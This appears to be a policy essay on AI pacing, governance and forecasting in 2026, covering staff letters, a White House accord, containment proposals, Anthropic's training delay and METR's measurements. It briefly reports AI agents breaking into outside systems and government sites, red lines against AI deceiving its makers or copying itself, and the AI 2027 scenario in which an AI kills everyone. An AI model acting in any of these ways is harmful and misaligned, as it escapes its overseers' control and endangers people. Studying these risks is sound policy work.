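The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. They argued that society may then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore wanted the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

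The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune after speaking to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold), begins by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

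Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the tools matter. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still races, either to get ahead of a rival that slows or to keep up with one that doesn't. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless each company can check that the other is keeping it. An agreement they could check would need to limit a specific quantity, such as the computing power spent on AI research, and give inspectors enough access to measure it. The signatories left these details open.

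The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but most of their colleagues did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nearly half of all the signatures came from Anthropic. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the percentages may understate support, but they do not show what the other 96% of staff at the three companies think.

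The signatories agreed that governments should prepare, but the comments they left beside their names show little agreement about what to prepare. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved.

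OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped to shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. The companies' support makes the letter less of a staff revolt than it first appears, and exposes the signatories to the charge that companies ask for rules that suit them. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in 2025. But if the companies cared only about sales, it would be odd for them to request tools that could one day slow them down.

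### Washington's answer

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with OpenAI's president signing for the company. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord asks for four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
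- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

These are reasonable things for a company to do, and an outside auditor could make a real difference. But nobody enforces them, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the text also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, so a company could hire a lenient firm and still keep its word. Trump called the pact "morally binding". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, standing with him, called the commitments voluntary, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

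The accord also did not provide the international tools the staff had requested to control the pace of development. Its four layers concern how carefully each company works, and no other government took part. The signatories agreed only that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Amodei told reporters that the pact was just a start, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

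On the same day, a senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews of AI models mandatory. The Senate can skip its usual lengthy procedure only if no senator objects, so one senator can block that shortcut, much as one government can block a decision in the CCW. Supporters can still bring such a bill back under the usual procedure, but that requires time on a crowded calendar and usually 60 votes out of 100.

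Congress had a more detailed model in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released in June. It would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The accord includes the audits but not the fines. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want to act, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

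Companies that want to slow down together without a law also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less or hold back better products, because this harms customers. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if everyone involved cared only about safety.

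The lawsuit may fail, since similar public statements are not the same as a deal. But it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against talking to rivals about pace. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because sharing methods for testing a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next one.

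### The October letter

On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, made a narrower request. According to dpa-AFX, they wanted anyone who develops or tests models capable of cyberattacks to keep them "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks, until there are safer ways to connect them. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containing such models, and a requirement to report failures to that body and eventually make the reports public.

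Officials could write this letter's requests into a rule now. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory's test machines are connected to the internet. Keeping them offline would not slow research much, although it would hinder tests of how models behave online. Some of the signatories' critics would say that testing a model only in isolation leaves people unprepared for how it acts outside.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the break-ins were mainly engineering failures and reveal little about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they described some of the incidents, which better isolation could have prevented, as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". People who accept either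 explanation could support the containment rule, since it is needed as much for careless engineering as for dangerous models. They disagree over whether containment is enough, and therefore over whether AI development needs to slow down.

Governments have done little in response. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. The Trump administration opposes any binding rule that might hinder innovation and prefers a voluntary code, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. No government had set up the international body by early December.

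### Talking to China

The usual objection to slowing AI in the West is that China would take the lead. When Trump signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Since 2023, a group of scientists has been trying to find out whether China and the West could agree on anything.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading Western researchers, such as Bengio, Russell and Hinton, together with Chinese ones, such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants called on governments to require registration of the largest models, and on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines. No AI system should seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, deceive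 its makers, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September they proposed that each country create an authority to prepare for AI emergencies, which would register models, collect incident reports and coordinate with its counterparts abroad. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

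The scientists therefore agree on a good deal, but it is hard to find a government that has acted because of them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but officials and other unofficial groups had discussed that subject for years. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline closely resembles what the scientists proposed in Venice, but it also resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers have used since 1963, and diplomats might have thought of it themselves after that summer's break-ins. Like the Pugwash conferences, the dialogues may have helped in ways that nobody can document.

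The longer a slowdown has to last, the more it needs China's cooperation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. On this estimate, the United States could slow down a little on its own without losing its lead. Researchers who think safety needs many years of extra work cannot rely on a lead of months, so they need an agreement with China.

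### Anthropic slows itself down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve security and alignment (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt.

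Amodei presented these as first steps towards a law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and he wants the government to be able to block models that become more capable without becoming safer. He opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

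The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, calculated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and a run that starts in January can use whatever researchers have learned by then. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

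All of these numbers depend on an uncertain forecast of how quickly AI will automate its own development. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on the best available estimates his proposals would gain less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that the legal wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared the race to driving through fog beside the Grand Canyon, thought Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wants the company to stop.

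Others doubt that outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had slowed at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it listed as a risk to its business. The announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% that day, though index funds also had to buy them. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the evaluators inside the companies have had less access than promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

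Still, the delay has some value as a precedent, because a company in a close race gave up some time and said publicly why. If its rivals don't follow, that will be useful evidence that voluntary pacing fails under competition, as the staff letter predicted.

### Did the letters matter, or the incidents?

Many people who followed these events would say that governments responded to incidents and ignored the letters, and the American record strongly supports them. Three years of letters led to no federal limits on any company's models. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Within weeks, the Trump administration was deciding who could use new models. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay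 the full release of another, as Nolan reports. These restrictions were binding, but they limited the use of finished models, not the development of new ones, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic by the end of the month.

The accord fits the same account. Its clause about models that hack into other systems follows directly from the summer's break-ins. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and how fast AI had begun to speed up its own development. In June he had written that the evidence of AI's power and risks had only recently become undeniable, and that until then only weaker measures had seemed possible.

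The opposite view is that the letters prepared the response and the incidents only determined when it came. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued more generally that a crisis opens a "window" in which governments are willing to act, but that it closes quickly, so they mostly choose from proposals that someone has already worked out. On this view, the letters of 2023 led to the Bletchley summit and then to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the drafters of California's law relied on. Obernolte and Trahan had written their audits and fines into a draft bill before anyone knew about the Hugging Face incident. Amodei took the name and goal of his plan from the staff letter, although he said events had changed his mind.

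Each step in that chain is uncertain. Sunak was already interested in AI before the statement on extinction, and California might have used another report. Kingdon also gives more credit to people who draft proposals than to those who sign letters, and most signatories of the 2023 letters drafted nothing. But his argument explains, as the incident account does not, why a government shocked by a break-in would ask for outside auditors and board committees rather than just better laboratory security.

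If a containment rule follows the October letter, the order of events won't show that the letter caused it, because the break-ins prompted the letter and could have prompted the rule too. A better method is to trace each provision of a new law to the earliest document that proposed it. A duty to keep dangerous models offline would be an obvious response to the Hugging Face incident, even without a letter. A waiting period before a model may help to build its successor would be harder to explain as a response to an incident, because none has yet involved a model doing that. It closely follows the Beijing red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval. Officials' emails and successive drafts, if journalists or historians can obtain them, would show whether the drafters knew about the earlier proposal.

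Comparing countries could also help show whether incidents or researchers' warnings influence governments more. AI agents broke into Australian government sites in 2026, while Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and has the longest official involvement with researchers' warnings. If Australia passes strict rules and Britain does not, incidents probably matter more. The comparison would be rough, since people in both countries read the same letters and news. The most direct test will come in Washington after January, when a new Congress decides whether to give the government any power over the pace of development or only over how companies contain their models.

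## Are researchers' forecasts good enough to plan by?

Estimates of how much time a waiting period would gain depend on a forecast. Most AI laws do too, because they take years to write and stay in force for many more. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. To predict what AI will be able to do when a law applies, legislators can survey experts, look at the results of forecasting tournaments, or extend a measured trend.

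### Asking the experts

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That forecast has held up better than most. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions from the previous six decades. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The experts' predictions closely resembled those of amateurs, as well as older predictions that had already failed.

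People who publish predictions may be unusually excited or unusually sceptical, so later researchers surveyed whole groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave probabilities for future years, and the team drew a curve through each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve passes 50%.

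That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the date moved to 2047 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median had moved 13 years in one year, after moving one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, which is presumably why the forecasts changed. An official who planned around the 2022 median would have been far from the field's view a year later. The year in which experts saw a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, and a government preparing for the worst has more use for that date than for the median.

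Individual researchers' views were also unstable before ChatGPT. In 2019, a different team resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that chance could explain the change.

The wording of a question can matter even more. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance to full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. People also give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance will reach 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research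 Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a more extreme case from a 2023 survey, in which a change of wording altered people's estimate of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to one in 15 million.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. When Toby Walsh asked the question of AI and robotics researchers and of readers of an article about a poker-playing program, the readers' median answer was 2039, far earlier than the researchers'.

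### Scoring forecasters

Surveys give people no reward for being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

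A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 50% to an event that happened scores 0.25, and someone who gave it 2% scores 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. Over many questions, people who are often confident and wrong get worse scores.

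By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their median dates were 2030 and 2035, respectively. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests. Across these four questions, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

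The same surge in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some areas. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

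Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did far better than members of the public. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. But individuals did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, and even group medians did not beat the second assumption. Both assumptions did well partly because most questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. For AI, assuming no change would have been badly wrong, while extending the trend was sensible.

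The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Asking the same people repeatedly shows how far their opinions move, which one-off surveys cannot do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which repeated a question about the timing of human-level AI from the first round, in summer 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth round, in which the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a coding test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the forecast, much earlier than expected.

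The panel also has problems with wording. The Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into days. Their answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as the chance they gave to the scenario itself. But someone who thought the scenario had almost no chance of coming true could still expect 23% of the panel to choose it, because people will always disagree about how to describe the state of AI. The Institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

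### Extending a trend

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, measures how long a task AI can complete. A task's length is the time it takes people with the relevant skills, though a model may finish much faster. METR times people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

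In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024, as it noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An official can turn this into a date. Suppose models can now do one-hour tasks, and a law ought to be ready when they can do a month's work, about 167 hours. Seven doublings turn one hour into 128, and about 0.4 of another doubling brings the total to 167. Multiplying 7.4 doublings by the doubling time gives the wait:

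| Doubling time | Months until a model can do a month's work | Date, if the count starts in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | 30 | September 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 26 | May 2027 |

The last row uses the rate of about tenfold growth a year implied by *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of models released in 2024 and 2025. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a government that started writing a similar law in March 2025 would finish in time if the horizon doubled every seven months, but far too late at either of the faster rates.

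Errors in the starting time horizon matter less to a forecast than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast dates by only five months if horizons double every four months.

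A bigger problem is that METR's tasks were almost all in software or research and had answers that a computer could check. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks because each attempt can be scored immediately. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

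METR has tried to fix this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the measurements by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

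Inside AI companies, agents have fallen far short of the benchmark trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares that trend with records of what AI agents did for researchers at OpenAI and Google. The trend implied that the best models could do tasks of about nine hours with 80% reliability. On researchers' actual requests, agents reached that reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who would often take far longer than someone who knows the particular code. Real requests are also vague, and some cannot be done at all, though Naam's figure for OpenAI partly allows for that.

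The same records show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, which a single time horizon does not show. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

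Neither surveys nor time horizons measure adoption. Grace's survey included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it was unclear how its results corresponded to real-world impact. A model that can do a month of an accountant's work affects accountants only once firms trust it, insurers cover it and firms reorganise their work around it.

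### Measuring from inside Anthropic

Forecasts based on past trends can be wrong when the pace of progress changes, and in 2026 the question was whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. They saw internal surveys, figures on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 staff.

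In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's caveat that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

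If the doubled pace carried over to time horizons, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and AI would reach month-long tasks in 15 months instead of 30. That is a large change to base on one investigation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, and a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in speed.

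Outsiders can't resolve the difference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

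McCandlish has a point about publication, but it doesn't apply to officials bound to secrecy. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors routinely read confidential records. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Until some government reads it, legislators have to take METR's word for a conclusion that could bring their deadline forward by more than a year.

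### Scenarios

Surveys and trends produce dates, while scenarios try to describe what a minister would face when those dates arrive. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, an imaginary American company's AI agents become better than any human programmer in early 2027, then speed up the company's research until it has superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing China and its AI eventually kills everyone, and one in which the company slows down and regains control.

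AI 2027 bases its story on extrapolated time horizons, estimates of how much each new model would speed up research, and exercises in which people played the companies and governments. It presents the story as one plausible course of events, and Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was 2028. During 2025 he and his colleagues changed their forecasts to dates several years later. After METR's November report he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones.

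The scenario's record so far is mixed. Mowshowitz estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the story, while Naam estimates that the original scenario overstated the length of real tasks that agents can now do by more than a hundredfold. One explanation is that AI can speed up research a good deal by doing thousands of small jobs under supervision, well before it can do long ones alone. Staff told METR in interviews that AI mainly assisted researchers, which fits this explanation.

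Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The same fear drives the bad ending of *AI 2027*, so reading the scenario did not necessarily push him towards the good one. Nobody has traced a government decision to the scenario.

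A vivid story helps show which decisions would be urgent and who would have to make them, but readers remember the year in the title. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and that even people who share his alarm are wrong to treat it as the baseline.

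### Probabilities of catastrophe

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore such estimates. Forecasters can estimate probabilities from similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. But humanity has never lost control of a superintelligent machine, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and we cannot check whose is good because the events are rare or have never happened.

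In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. So a minister can't settle this disagreement by trusting whoever forecasts the short term best.

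If officials weighed costs and benefits by expected deaths, their choice of policy would depend on how a survey phrased its question. With eight billion people, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 240 million deaths, and a 0.38% chance to about 30 million. Officials might accept almost any restriction at either figure. But with the survey wording that produced an estimate of one in 15 million, the expected toll would be about 530 people, and most restrictions would look absurd.

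People who favour using these estimates reply that every policy relies on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Doing nothing about loss of control assumes that the risk is small or distant, and building a large institute to test models assumes that it is serious enough to need one now. Since officials must rely on a forecast anyway, it is better to state the odds so that others can challenge them and later compare them with what happened.

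The reply is correct, but an implicit forecast need not be a single number. A government can require incident reports because they would be worth their modest cost whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. It needs something closer to a real estimate only for policies such as a long pause, which would be expensive if the danger is remote and vital if it is near. For those policies, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious. The estimates can still show how far experts disagree, which is a reason to prefer measures that work across the whole range.

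### Which forecasts to rely on

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or so are good enough to plan by, at least for tasks with checkable answers. In a survey several groups organised for 2025, the combined forecast of benchmark scores was about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A regulator can use forecasts like this to decide how many testers to hire and which tests will soon be too easy. It should allow for capabilities arriving earlier than forecast, since that was how most of the larger forecasting mistakes of the past few years turned out.

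The date of a distant milestone is much less certain, so it makes sense to check whether a law would work at both an early date and a late one. In the time horizon example, these are September 2027 and July 2029. A law that would work only at the later date needs an emergency power or a faster route through the legislature.

Forecasts of social effects are weaker still, because they depend on guesses about buyers, voters and institutions as well as technology. The combined forecast for 2025 underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Institute's panel later considered a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI advances rapidly. This estimate can suggest what to study, such as the effect on pensions, but a finance ministry should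 not put it in a budget. Economists and doctors are also at least as qualified as AI researchers to make it.

### Rules that need no date

Some rules don't depend on predicting dates. Under an if-then rule, for example, a developer whose model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon would have to protect the model from theft and block requests for such help before releasing it. People who disagree about when models will reach that point can accept such a rule partly because it imposes almost no burden until then.

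Such rules depend on good measurement, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document the company added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning line. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected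 of future models and its overall rate of progress.

Here the company wrote the condition, measured itself against it, decided when it was met and controlled what outsiders could read. The outside review still mattered, because without it the public would have had only the August statement. A law could require such reviews. OpenAI says that companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

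A law also has to specify what happens when the measurement is unclear. METR's range for the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3, includes a threshold of two. Anthropic would not yet have met that threshold if evaluators had to be confident that the speed-up exceeds two, but it would have if they only had to be unable to rule that out. Legislators can choose between these rules in advance, which requires a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

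If-then rules still require some forecasting, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours and that the necessary safeguard takes eight months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the rule must take effect at 40 hours. At a doubling time of seven months, the rule could take effect at about 72 hours, but at two months it would have to start at ten. The legislature therefore needs an estimate of the current pace, which is the kind of forecast researchers make best, and a quick way for officials to lower the trigger when the pace increases. The yearly review in California's law is a start, but at the fastest of these rates the horizon would double six times between reviews.

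## Can provably safe systems be built before regulation?

An if-then rule obliges developers to have a safeguard ready, so the legislature has to decide what counts as one. The most demanding candidate is a mathematical proof that a system will follow a stated rule. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a wider family of methods with the same aim. They trace the paper partly to the 2023 Bletchley summit, where they discovered how similar their plans were.

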